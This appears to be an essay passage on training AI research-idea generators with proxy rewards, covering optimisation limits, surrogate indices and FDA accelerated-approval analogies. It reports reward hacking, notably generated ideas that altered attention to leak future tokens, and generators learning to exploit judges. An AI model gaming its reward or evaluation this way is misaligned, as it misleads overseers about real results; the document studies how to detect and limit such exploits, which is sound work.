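| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

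Changing the penalty improved glucose control a lot but barely helped the chatbot. The chatbot writes one answer, which leads to no later situations, so only the switch from KL to chi-squared could help. A generator that writes a proposal in one go is similar, but one that plans and runs a series of experiments is more like the insulin controller and would probably benefit more.

These results use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward in each case. A designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the weight that way, but the theory suggests a weight based on $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The designer could estimate $r$ from a random audit of the original generator's ideas.

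### Training on real experiments

A designer could try to avoid these problems by running each idea and rewarding the result. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, using a system that turns ideas into code. For each idea, a language model writes ten versions of the code changes, with up to two rounds of repairs. The system runs the first version that fits into the existing program and reports the score.

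They built two environments:

- **Pre-training.** The generator proposes ways to train a small language model with 124 million parameters faster. The original goal was to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text as quickly as possible. To give every run the same length, they trained for 25 minutes and used 1 divided by the final loss as the reward.
- **Post-training.** The generator proposes better ways to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. The reward is the highest accuracy on a validation set within a fixed time.

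Even these rewards had exploits. Several times during early development, some ideas changed the model's attention mechanism so that it could see the future tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues fixed this by making the model predict one token at a time during evaluation. For the maths task, they also kept the evaluation code where the system couldn't change it.

The leak was especially dangerous because the reward was an inverse loss, which has no upper limit. A model without the leak that has a loss of 3.25 earns 0.31, but one that uses the leaked answers to get its loss down to 0.1 earns 10. If one idea in a group of 128 earned 10 and the others all earned 0.31, the usual rescaling would give that idea a score of 11.3 and each of the others a slightly negative score.

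#### Search

Si and colleagues first used the results to guide a search, without training the generator. In each round, the model wrote variations on earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, as well as completely new ideas. At first it wrote equal numbers of each, and later rounds contained more variations.

| Task | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
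| Pre-training (time to reach the target loss) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The search took at most ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round for post-training and 80 for pre-training. In a comparison with GPT-5 on pre-training, it clearly beat drawing the same number of ideas independently and keeping the best, so the model was using earlier results and not just getting more attempts.

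The best post-training result came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the second round, after it found that a simpler training objective worked better and then tuned the settings. The best human results came from a class of Stanford students for post-training and a public competition for pre-training. In December 2025, people were still far ahead in pre-training. The experiments didn't test whether the winning ideas would also help larger models.

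#### Reinforcement learning

They then trained a generator, Qwen3-30B, with the same rewards. The average accuracy of its ideas for post-training rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, counting failed runs as zero. The average reward for its pre-training ideas rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the best idea in each round didn't improve.

The generator had learned to keep proposing two simple changes: replacing one standard normalisation layer with another, and averaging the model's weights over the course of training. Versions of these made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start of pre-training and 119 of 128 by the end. The generator also spent less time reasoning, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning were more complicated and more likely to crash.

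The reward design explains much of this. A failed run earned 0, the baseline earned about 0.307, and the best idea from the whole search earned 0.318. Relative to the baseline, a crash lowered the reward about 27 times as much as the best idea raised it. An idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn more on average than a safe change that had no effect. The final average reward, 0.246, was still below the baseline's, so the generator could improve its average just by crashing less often.

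The reward measured the experiments correctly here, unlike in the exploits above. Training raised the average, but a research laboratory usually cares more about its best ideas. A search can discard its failures once it finds something good, whereas in standard reinforcement learning each failure pushes the model towards safer ideas.

Si and colleagues briefly tried three fixes on the post-training task. They gave the generator the previous round's results, rewarded longer outputs, and penalised ideas that resembled earlier ones. The similarity penalty kept the ideas varied, but the rewards did not improve much. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* that training methods that reward novelty and diversity often work for storytelling but struggle in science, where an idea also has to be correct.

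Another option would be to reward only improvements over the baseline, with zero for both a crash and a change that does nothing. A risky idea would then be worth proposing if it had any real chance of a gain. But random noise would also look like improvement, so the designer would have to repeat the experiment before giving the reward. Better coding models should help too, because fewer ambitious ideas would crash.

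A proxy is also harder to check when the ideas are less diverse. If 119 of 128 ideas are versions of the same two changes, auditing more of those 119 reveals little about how well the proxy scores other ideas.

### Choosing a limit

Every limit on how hard a proxy is optimised loses some good ideas if the proxy is sound. The first example can show how many are lost and how much protection the designer gains.

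For best-of-$n$, a KL budget and a cap on the number of candidates are the same limit, and the cap is easier to understand and enforce. A cap of 50 ideas instead of 1,000 raises the expected true value from −1.30 to 0.92. If there were no exploits, the same change would lower the expected true value from 1.62 to 1.12, a loss of 31%. The right cap depends on how common exploits are, which the designer doesn't know in advance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which harder selection must eventually reduce the true reward, and introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the best setting.

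For reinforcement learning, the designer needs a KL budget, a limit on how far the generator can move from the original model, preferably based on earlier runs of the same training method. The budget also limits useful changes, such as learning to write clearer experimental plans. It won't necessarily preserve diversity, because a generator can start repeating a few common ideas without moving far from the original model.

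**Early stopping on audited outcomes** adapts to the actual proxy, so it gives up little if the proxy is sound. But it needs many final outcomes, because it compares averages. To distinguish the best of 50 from the best of 200, where the expected true value has fallen to 0.58, the designer would have to carry out about 170 ideas at each setting for the difference to be twice its standard error. At $2,700 per idea, that would cost more than $900,000.

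Looking for exploits directly is much cheaper. At 200 candidates, 18% of winners are exploits, so carrying out 15 winners gives a 95% chance that at least one is an exploit. That would cost about $40,000, though someone would still have to tell exploits from ordinary failures.

The designer can pick an idea at random from the 20 highest-scoring of 1,000, instead of taking the top one. AI researchers call a system that chooses this way a quantilizer. No kind of idea can then be more than 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a random pick from all 1,000, so exploits make up at most about 5% of the choices. In the example, the expected true value is about 1.0, compared with −1.30 for taking the highest-scoring of 1,000 ideas and 0.92 for taking the highest-scoring of 50.

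Picking at random from the 20 highest-scoring ideas does better than taking the best of 50, with about the same share of exploits, because it never picks an idea outside the top 2%. If there were no exploits, it would give a gain of 1.21, a quarter less than the 1.62 from picking the highest-scoring idea. It also has a 95% chance of passing over that idea, which may be the best one. Carrying out several of the 20 would reduce the loss.

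The fraction of top-scoring outputs to choose from can't be too small, because choosing among the top 0.1% would select only exploits. Kwa and colleagues proved that choosing at random above a threshold also fails when errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, because the chosen outputs become no better than average as the threshold rises.

A similar rule could work in training. The designer would give a reward of 1 to any idea that would score in the top 2% of the original generator's ideas, and 0 to the rest. Under the exact solution from the first section, all rewarded ideas become more likely by the same factor, which can't exceed 50 however small the KL penalty is. Real training may not reach that solution, and could still settle on one or two safe ideas that earn the reward.

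Averaging several proxies helps if their errors differ. Two proxies that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value, and independent errors, have a correlation of 0.63 with it when averaged. Four such proxies have a correlation of 0.76. But if the errors of two proxies have a correlation of 0.8, averaging only raises the correlation with the true value to 0.52. The errors of two language models with similar training may well be that strongly correlated, so combining a language-model judge with a small experiment is probably better than combining two such judges.

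Averaging the scores of several proxies doesn't remove an exploit that gets an extreme score on one of them. Requiring ideas to pass every proxy removes the exploit unless it works on all of them, but it also rejects more good ideas. If 80% of good ideas pass each of three proxies and the proxies' errors are independent, only 51% of good ideas pass all three. The ideas that remain are likely to be conventional, since an unusual idea has to score well on three different proxies.

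## How can late outcomes correct rewards already given?

Limiting optimisation reduces the damage a faulty proxy can do, but the generator has still learned from the faulty scores. Final outcomes, which sometimes arrive years after the reward, show which ideas the proxy misjudged. Drug regulators have the same problem when they approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, and they have a formal procedure for revisiting the approval.

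### Accelerated approval

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the HIV epidemic. A company with a drug for a serious disease can get approval by showing an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check for that benefit. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial shows the benefit, and can withdraw it otherwise.

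The FDA approved 278 applications through accelerated approval between 1992 and 2021. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite an analysis in which half of them had converted to regular approval, after a median of 3.2 years. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reports in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that 13% had ended in withdrawal. In 2022, 104 applications still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of these had a trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late.

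Early access has also helped many patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs alone had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. That averages about three and a half months per patient, but some of the drugs greatly extended life and others probably did nothing.

Conversion to regular approval doesn't always mean a drug helped. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* followed 46 approvals for more than five years. The FDA converted 63% of them, but only 43% had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. One reason is that a confirmatory trial can use a surrogate too. Of 19 conversions outside cancer, ten relied on surrogate measures, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. A designer makes the same mistake by using one judge's score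 to confirm another's.

The most controversial case was Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that clears amyloid plaques from the brain. The FDA's advisory committee voted against regular approval because the evidence that it helped patients was too weak. In June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval anyway, based on its effect on plaques, and three committee members resigned. Biogen, the manufacturer, initially charged $56,000 a year. It pulled the drug from the market in January 2024 (AJMC, 2025). It also shut down the confirmatory trial, which had enrolled about 1,000 patients (Pink Sheet).

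So the trial that should have corrected the decision never finished. The FDA also turned to the surrogate after its advisers had found the evidence on the final outcome disappointing. The equivalent for a research generator would be to keep rewarding an idea for its judged promise after the full experiment gave poor results.

### Starting the final study early

Confirmatory trials finish sooner if they start before approval. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 cancer approvals that later converted to full approval. The median time to conversion was 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at approval, and 5.59 years when it wasn't. Part of the difference is the head start, and companies may start sooner when they expect good results. But approval also slows a trial that hasn't recruited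 its patients, because few people will risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of every year, and the FDA can withdraw approvals faster. The two withdrawals that companies contested before the reform took 11 and 30 months, and the only contested one since took seven.

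Under FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a confirmatory trial must have a realistic completion date, enough progress and planning to suggest it will finish on time, and at least some enrolled patients to count as underway. The FDA may require full enrolment if recruitment would be especially hard after approval. RAPS reported that, under a companion guidance from December 2024, the FDA won't consider accelerated approval when an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible. Both guidances were still drafts in spring 2026.

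A confirmatory trial can count as "under way" when it has barely started. *When is a Confirmatory Trial "Underway" or Conducted with "Due Diligence" Enough for Accelerated Approval?* (Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine, 2025) describes a melanoma treatment that the FDA approved in February 2024. In January, its confirmatory trial had randomised five of a planned 670 patients. In March, the FDA refused two applications for a lymphoma drug because the confirmatory study had begun only a preliminary safety stage.

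Some trials are still late. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (Dardouri and DiStefano, 2026) found 24 confirmatory requirements overdue in January 2026, by a median of about 4.6 months. Seven were more than a year late.

Someone also has to act on a negative result. The ASCO Post's *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn* reports that accelerated approvals were withdrawn between 1 and 47 months after a negative trial was published. Doctors reacted faster. Use of atezolizumab for breast cancer had been rising, but it fell once the negative results were out. Unlike doctors, a research generator won't respond to a negative result until someone changes its reward or retrains it.

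Designers should start the final experiments for an audit sample when they first use a proxy as a reward, and set aside the money to finish them. They should also decide in advance what they will change if the results are bad. For example, if fewer than a fifth of the audited ideas in a class succeed, the proxy could lose half its weight in that class. Overdue results could also lower the weight, so that nobody benefits from delay.

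### Refitting the predictor

To learn from a late result, the designer has to know how the idea earned its reward. For every idea, including the rejected ones, it is worth storing:

- the full text, the hypothesis class and the baseline;
- every proxy score and the reward computed from them;
- the versions of the generator and the judge;
- the audit probability;
- the date the experiment started, and its result or current status.

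When results arrive, the designer can use these records to refit the formula that turns proxies into a reward. Suppose the old reward added a judge's score to the gain in a small experiment. Idea A scores 9 and gains 1, for a total of 10, and idea B scores 5 and gains 4, for a total of 9. The formula that best predicts the later results is 0.1 times the judge's score plus 0.6 times the experimental gain. The new rewards are 1.5 for A and 2.9 for B, so B now ranks above A.

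Economists call this kind of prediction a surrogate index. If $S$ is the set of early proxies, $X$ is what the designer knew beforehand and $Y$ is the final outcome, the index is

$$h(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x].$$

The designer estimates $h$ from old ideas with known outcomes. The predicted benefit of a new idea is its average value of $h$ minus the baseline's. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes an even simpler version, the autosurrogate, which multiplies the early effect on a metric by a conversion factor. The 0.3 and 0.9 used earlier to convert small-run gains into full-scale gains are such factors.

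*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the index. For research ideas, they would mean the following:

1. The comparison between the idea and the baseline is fair, as it would be if the designer assigned them at random to datasets or teams.
2. The proxies together capture every way in which the idea affects the final outcome. This is Prentice's criterion applied to a set of proxies, and it becomes more plausible as the set grows.
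3. The same proxies and background predict the same average outcome for new ideas as for old ones.

Training can violate the third assumption, because if the generator learns to exploit the judge, the same score no longer predicts the same outcome. The designer therefore has to keep refitting the index with results from recent ideas.

Hidden common causes can also bias the index. A fashionable topic may earn high early scores and also attract skilled people who make its ideas work. The index then treats the effect of their skill as an effect of the early score. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects. The background variables can also make the index easier to game. Margueritte and colleagues note that clinical trials generally don't accept endpoints that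 depend on such variables, partly because people could use them to manipulate the estimated effect. A generator could similarly raise its reward by choosing topics for which the index predicts good outcomes, so the designer should compare each idea only with others for the same research goal.

The index has done well in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers waited 18 months to compare the index's estimates with those based on actual revenue. After the first month of data, the two were indistinguishable. Targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months, without the index, did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) also reached a favourable conclusion about the index at Netflix. But companies have many customers and can repeat similar experiments,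 while a research generator may have 50 final outcomes for very different ideas. With so few, a designer can probably estimate only two or three weights reliably.

### Combining early and late signals

A designer can wait for a complete batch of results before refitting, but may want to use each signal as it arrives. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) does this for a recommendation system, where it takes weeks to learn whether people keep returning to something they were shown. It combines all the signals so far in a Bayesian filter, which updates a belief about each option and weights precise signals more than noisy ones.

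For a research idea, the belief might start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, where 0 is the value of an average idea. If each signal equals the true value plus independent noise, the filter gives:

| Signal | Reading | Noise variance | Mean after update | Variance after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 2.0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Small experiment | −1.0 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Full experiment | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.68 | 0.08 |

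The judge's high score raises the estimate at first, but the full experiment has thirty times as much weight, so its result largely determines the final estimate. The designer has to estimate the noise variances from past outcomes. If the designer underestimates the judge's noise, the first estimate will be too high.

The system also has to choose options while it is uncertain. An earlier version, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from the belief about each option and picks the option with the highest draw. The system therefore still tries options with a slightly lower mean but a large variance. In a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, the 2025 method significantly outperformed methods that used only early signals or only late ones.

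Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out when early signals help at all. A learner chooses between $K$ options for $T$ rounds, sees one of $|S|$ possible early signals immediately, and learns the loss $d$ rounds later. (The Audited Surrogate Bandit has no such delay.) If each signal keeps the same relationship to the loss, regret grows at a rate of about

$$\sqrt{(K + \min\{|S|, d\})\,T}.$$

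If the relationship can change arbitrarily, the rate is $\sqrt{(K+d)\,T}$, the same as with no early signals. With 8 options, 10 possible signals, a delay of 1,000 rounds and 100,000 rounds in total, the expression for a stable relationship is about 1,340 and this one is about 10,040, so a stable proxy makes the bound about seven times smaller. A generator that learns to exploit its proxy destroys that stability, and in the worst case the early signal then does not improve the rate.

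### Spreading a late reward over earlier steps

Some generators choose an idea, plan a pilot, write the code and run the full experiment. If the only reward comes at the end, training can't easily tell which step deserved it. Reward redistribution divides the final reward among the steps according to how each one changed the predicted outcome. If $g_t$ is the predicted chance of success after step $t$, that step earns

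$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1},$$

and the actual outcome replaces the last prediction.

Suppose a project starts with a predicted 20% chance of success. The prediction rises to 50% once the generator has chosen its idea, falls to 40% after it plans a weak pilot, and rises to 70% after it writes good code. Then the full experiment fails. Each step earns the change in the prediction, so the rewards are +0.3, −0.1, +0.3 and −0.7. Their sum is −0.2, the difference between the outcome of 0 and the starting prediction of 0.2. Bad intermediate predictions can give credit to the wrong steps, but they can't change this sum.

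The credit may well be misplaced here, because the full experiment gets all the blame when perhaps the idea could never have worked. If similar projects also fail, the designer can refit the predictor, which might then give 25% after the idea, 20% after the pilot plan and 25% after the code. The rewards for the four steps become +0.05, −0.05, +0.05 and −0.25, so the generator gets far less credit for choosing the idea.

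### Retraining the generator and reopening rejected ideas

A corrected predictor gives better rewards from then on, but the generator keeps the habits it learned from the old ones. Under the exact solution from the first section, training the original model $\pi$ on the old reward gives $\mu_{\text{old}} \propto \pi\, e^{r_{\text{old}}/\lambda}$. If the designer continues from there and measures the KL penalty from $\mu_{\text{old}}$, the result is

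$$\mu \propto \mu_{\text{old}}\, e^{r_{\text{new}}/\lambda} = \pi\, e^{(r_{\text{old}} + r_{\text{new}})/\lambda}.$$

The old reward remains in full, including its errors. The designer should instead measure the penalty from the original model, because the solution is then $\pi\, e^{r_{\text{new}}/\lambda}$, which does not include the old reward.

Training can reward only what the generator writes, so even with the right penalty, a generator may never return to ideas it has stopped proposing. If one kind of idea made up 10% of the original output and the old reward underrated it by a point, training at $\lambda = 0.2$ cuts its share to about 0.07%. A generator that writes eight ideas per goal would then produce one such idea roughly every 170 goals. Restarting from the original model brings the share back to 10% but requires a new training run, so it makes sense to save this for large corrections,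 such as finding that higher proxy scores go with worse outcomes in a whole class.

Neither step recovers the good ideas that the old reward rejected. To recover those, the designer can score the stored ideas again with the new predictor, which takes much less effort than an experiment. Regulators sometimes do something similar. The FDA refused to review the first application for Forzinity, a drug for the rare genetic disorder Barth syndrome, and rejected a second. But Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the agency also suggested muscle strength as a surrogate, and it granted accelerated approval on a new application in September 2025.

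Rechecking rejected ideas with a new predictor can recover good ones, but trying too many predictors also lets bad ones through. A predictor that passes 2% of worthless ideas by luck will pass about 20 out of 1,000. If the designer tries five such predictors with independent errors and reopens any idea that passes at least one, about 96 will get through. The designer should choose the new predictor before applying it to the archive, and test the reopened ideas like any others.

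### Results that arrive early

The first results to arrive can be unrepresentative. Suppose 30% of ideas will succeed, but failures become clear after 3 months and successes only after 18. At month 6, every idea with a result is a failure, so a predictor refitted on those results would predict that every idea fails.

The bias lasts for years if a laboratory keeps starting new ideas. Suppose it starts ten at the beginning of each month, of which seven will fail and three will succeed, and that failures are known after 3 months and successes after 18. By the end of month 24, the failures are known for 22 batches and the successes for only 7. The laboratory has then recorded 154 failures and 21 successes, an apparent success rate of 12% when the true rate is 30%. Even after five years, the apparent rate is only 24%.

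Weighting by time to resolution corrects this. Each result counts in inverse proportion to the share of ideas that started early enough for such a result to be known:

| | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resolution | 3 months | 18 months |
| Batches old enough, out of 24 | 22 | 7 |
| Results so far | 154 | 21 |
| Weight | 24/22 | 24/7 |
| Weighted results | 168 | 72 |

The weighted success rate is $72/240 = 30\%$, the correct rate. Statisticians call this method inverse probability of censoring weighting, and it follows the same logic as dividing by an audit probability. It works only if old and new ideas take equally long to resolve. It also can't help at month 6, because there are no successes to weight, so the designer has to wait or use results from earlier projects.

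The designer can also learn from an idea that has no result yet. Suppose 30 out of 100 ideas will succeed, and by month 3 80% of the failures are known but none of the successes are. By then 56 ideas have failed, and 30 of the remaining 44 will succeed. An idea that is still running therefore has a 68% chance of success, up from 30% at the start. Counting unresolved ideas as failures would penalise the most promising ones.

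Cancer drugs show the opposite pattern. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a proven survival benefit converted to regular approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. Withdrawals took 3.82 years, compared with 3.10 for conversions. Early results therefore make these drugs look better than they are, and Tibau and colleagues treat a late trial as a warning sign. Of the 166 approvals they identified, 102 had converted, 30 had ended in withdrawal and 34 were unresolved. The conversion rate is 77% among the resolved cases, but the final rate could be between 61% and 82%. A designer has to find out from past projects whether early results are biased upward or downward.

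Differences in how long hypothesis classes take to produce outcomes can do the most harm. If software ideas and chemistry ideas both succeed 30% of the time, but software successes take 3 months and chemistry successes take 18, then the observed success rates at month 6 are 30% and 0%. A generator trained on those figures would stop proposing chemistry ideas.

### When the generator and the field have moved on

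Because designers keep retraining the generator, an old result may reveal little about the ideas it writes now. The designer can correct for this by weighting each old result by how often the current generator produces such an idea, divided by how often the old one did. These weights are too unstable to use for exact texts. If each word becomes 1% more likely, the weight of a 300-word text rises by a factor of about 20. It is more practical to compare how often the two generators propose each class of hypothesis.

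For example, suppose 45 of 50 old results concern class A and 5 concern class B, but 90% of the current generator's ideas belong to class B. The weights are then 0.11 for class A and 9 for class B, and the effective number of results, by the usual formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is about 6. Nearly all the information about current ideas comes from the five class B results, so new audits should focus on class B.

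The field can also change before a late outcome is known. BioPharma Dive reports that changes in the standard of care were among the main reasons confirmatory trials were late. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, control-group patients in cancer trials often receive the new drug once their disease gets worse, which helps them but makes the drug's effect on survival look smaller. In research, other laboratories may similarly adopt a good idea before its final test, so that the current baseline already includes it and the measured gain is close to zero.

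The designer should therefore keep a copy of the best method available when each idea was proposed. If an idea beats that method by five points, the designer should train the predictor on the five-point gain, even if the field has since improved by six. To decide whether the idea is still worth using, the designer should compare it with the best current method.

### Separating the idea from its execution

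A good idea can fail because someone carried it out badly. Suppose 30% of ideas are good, and that a good idea succeeds in half of all attempts while a bad one succeeds in 5%. One success raises the chance that an idea is good to 81%, while one failure lowers it only to 18%. A second failure, by an independent team, lowers it to 11%. A single failure should therefore lower the reward much less than a single success raises it.

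The people who carry out an idea should record what they changed. If a team never managed to run the core method, the designer should treat the result as missing, because counting it as a failure would teach the generator to avoid ideas that are hard to build, much as crashes did in Si, Yang and colleagues' experiments. But the difficulty depends partly on the idea, so the designer should predict the chance of a working implementation separately and include it in the reward.

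Because repeating an experiment is expensive, a designer may repeat only the failures that the predictor had rated highly. If the designer then counts an idea as successful when either attempt works, a highly rated bad idea with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 9.75% chance of being counted as successful. The designer should record both results and train the predictor on the success rate across attempts.

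## When is the speed of early signals worth the risk of misdirected search?

Every safeguard described so far takes time or money that a laboratory could spend trying more ideas. How much caution makes sense depends on how much time an early signal saves and how much damage a wrong one does, and medicine has some evidence on both.

### The time that surrogates save

*Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) examined the trials behind 188 approved uses of 107 cancer drugs. The FDA based 72% of these approvals on a surrogate, either progression-free survival or response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrink. For advanced cancers, the median study took 25 months with response rate, 31 with progression-free survival and 33 with overall survival. After adjusting for how quickly the trials recruited and how many treatments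 the patients had already tried, Chen and colleagues estimated that response rate saved 19 months compared with overall survival, and progression-free survival saved 11.

The 11-month saving is smaller than the gap between endpoints might suggest. *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making* cites a study of metastatic breast cancer in which median progression-free survival was 7.1 months and median overall survival was 21.6, a gap of more than 14 months. But trials also need time to recruit patients, and a faster endpoint does not make patients enroll any faster. At the median size and recruitment rate that Chen and colleagues report, recruitment takes about 21 months for a trial of overall survival and 15 for a trial of response rate. They estimate that the 11 months is about 12% of the time it takes to develop a drug.

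A judge's score for a research idea saves far more time than a surrogate endpoint does, because it replaces the whole experiment, while a surrogate only shortens the wait after doctors have given patients the drug. But without an experiment, the score rests on much weaker evidence than the surrogate does.

### Research that firms neglect because results come late

Slow outcomes also affect which research people do. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. A trial of a treatment for metastatic cancer took 3 years. A trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread took 18 years, because those patients live much longer. A US patent lasts 20 years and companies usually file when they discover a drug, so an 18-year trial would use up most of the patent. A company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute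 paid for the long one.

The same pattern appears in a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients with metastatic cancer, about 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, and only about 500 tested ways to prevent cancer. This could be because better treatments for early cancers are harder to find, so Budish and colleagues looked at blood cancers, for which the FDA accepts surrogates based on blood and bone marrow. In their data, surrogates supported 92% of approvals for blood cancers and 53% of those for other cancers.

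Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same five-year survival rate. The coefficients imply a gap of 78% after adjusting for the number of patients, and 59% after adjusting for years of life lost. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the others. This is good evidence that the faster endpoint explains the gap, because if blood cancers had attracted more trials due to easier science, the ones that kill quickly should have had more trials too.

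Budish and colleagues estimate that each extra year of delay reduces research investment by 7–23%. They also estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of slower trials, though they call this figure "rough at best". The 95% interval for its monetary value runs from $7 billion to $172 billion.

A designer who avoids proxies and trains a research generator only on final outcomes may cause the same neglect. Ideas with quick outcomes would supply most of the rewards, so the generator would learn to propose them.

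The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, uses this evidence in *Proxy Praxis* (2025) to argue for more surrogates. Shorter trials cost less, so companies can test more treatments and learn sooner from the failures. (The Institute describes the 112% as private investment, but Budish and colleagues counted trials, including publicly funded ones.) It also admits that many existing surrogates are weak, citing a review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients, and only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong associations.

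The evidence from blood cancers supports favoring speed only where the surrogate is good. Budish and colleagues describe the blood cancer surrogates as apparently valid, and survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers. Faster trials with a misleading surrogate would also have attracted research, but without the same benefit to patients.

### When validity matters more than the number of ideas

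Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation. Over the same period, chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many molecules a year, and testing a molecule became far cheaper. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, suggest that the tests became worse at predicting what works in people, and that this outweighed the gains in speed.

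In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate drug has a score on a screening test and a true outcome, both normally distributed. The correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. A candidate passes if its score is above one threshold, and it is a true positive if its outcome is also above a second threshold. Passing only the top thousandth of candidates instead of the top hundredth means screening ten times as many for each pass, so the screening threshold also measures throughput. Scannell and Bosley calculated the share of passing candidates that were true positives when 1% of all candidates were good and when only one in 100,000 was.

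Across much of the range, raising the correlation by 0.1 did more good than screening ten times as many candidates. Many people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice. When the correlation was very low, screening more candidates barely helped.

A similar calculation works for best-of-$n$ sampling. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true value, the best-scoring of 100 ideas has an expected true value 0.75 standard deviations above average. Scoring 1,000 ideas raises this to 0.97, but using a judge with a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 1.00 with only 100 ideas. If the correlation is already 0.6, scoring more ideas helps more, since 1,000 ideas give 1.94 while raising the correlation to 0.7 gives 1.76. The model judges that Bao and colleagues tested never correlated above 0.35 with scientists' ratings, so designers should probably improve such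 judges before scoring more ideas with them.

Adding weak tests is a poor substitute for one good test. Scannell and Bosley considered tests that each pass the top tenth of candidates, when a tenth of all candidates are good:

| Tests in a row | Correlation | Candidates screened per true positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.3 | About 739 |

Even after four tests with a correlation of 0.3, 52% of the candidates that pass are false positives. A second test can also make selection worse if its results mostly match those of the first and are only weakly related to the outcome. This is a real risk when a designer adds another language model as a judge.

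In Scannell and Bosley's model, falling validity could explain the rising costs, but they did not measure how validity changed over those 60 years. They hypothesise that it fell because once a valid model of a disease has led to good treatments, researchers move on to diseases without a valid model. Research generators could run into the same problem as they use up the questions that have reliable proxies.

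### How a wrong surrogate misdirects later research

The correlations in this model range from 0 to 0.98, so the worst possible test is uninformative and only wastes effort. A proxy that is negatively correlated with the outcome it stands for does more harm, and its effects can spread to research that never used it.

The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer after a trial in which it improved progression-free survival. Later trials found a smaller effect on progression and no improvement in overall survival, and the FDA revoked the approval. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* notes that a leading US guideline still listed the treatment years later. It warns that such approvals can create an incorrect standard of care, which later trials use as their comparison. A research field has the same problem if a method with a misleading early result becomes the standard baseline.

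Approving one drug on a surrogate can also lead to more approvals on the same surrogate. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy because it slightly increased a muscle protein called dystrophin. The agency's scientific staff and advisory committee had recommended against approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, the FDA then approved three more drugs on the same surrogate, and no completed study had confirmed a benefit from any of them. The surrogate may turn out to predict benefit, but if it doesn't, the FDA will have approved all four drugs on a faulty measure.

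Critics also point out that surrogates have rarely led to proven benefits. Kim and Prasad followed up the cancer drugs that the FDA approved on surrogates from 2008 to 2012, as reported in The ASCO Post's *Few Oncology Drugs Approved on Surrogate Endpoints Currently Have Evidence of Survival Benefit*. By August 2015, 14% had improved overall survival, 50% had not, and the effect of the other 36% was unknown. Some of the drugs had been available for only three years, so the 14% figure probably rose later. A drug can also help patients feel better without extending their lives.

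### A model of speed and misdirection

A noisy proxy only slows a search, because many of its errors cancel out. A consistently biased proxy does more damage in a long search, because each round builds on the previous round's mistake and a faster search moves further in the wrong direction.

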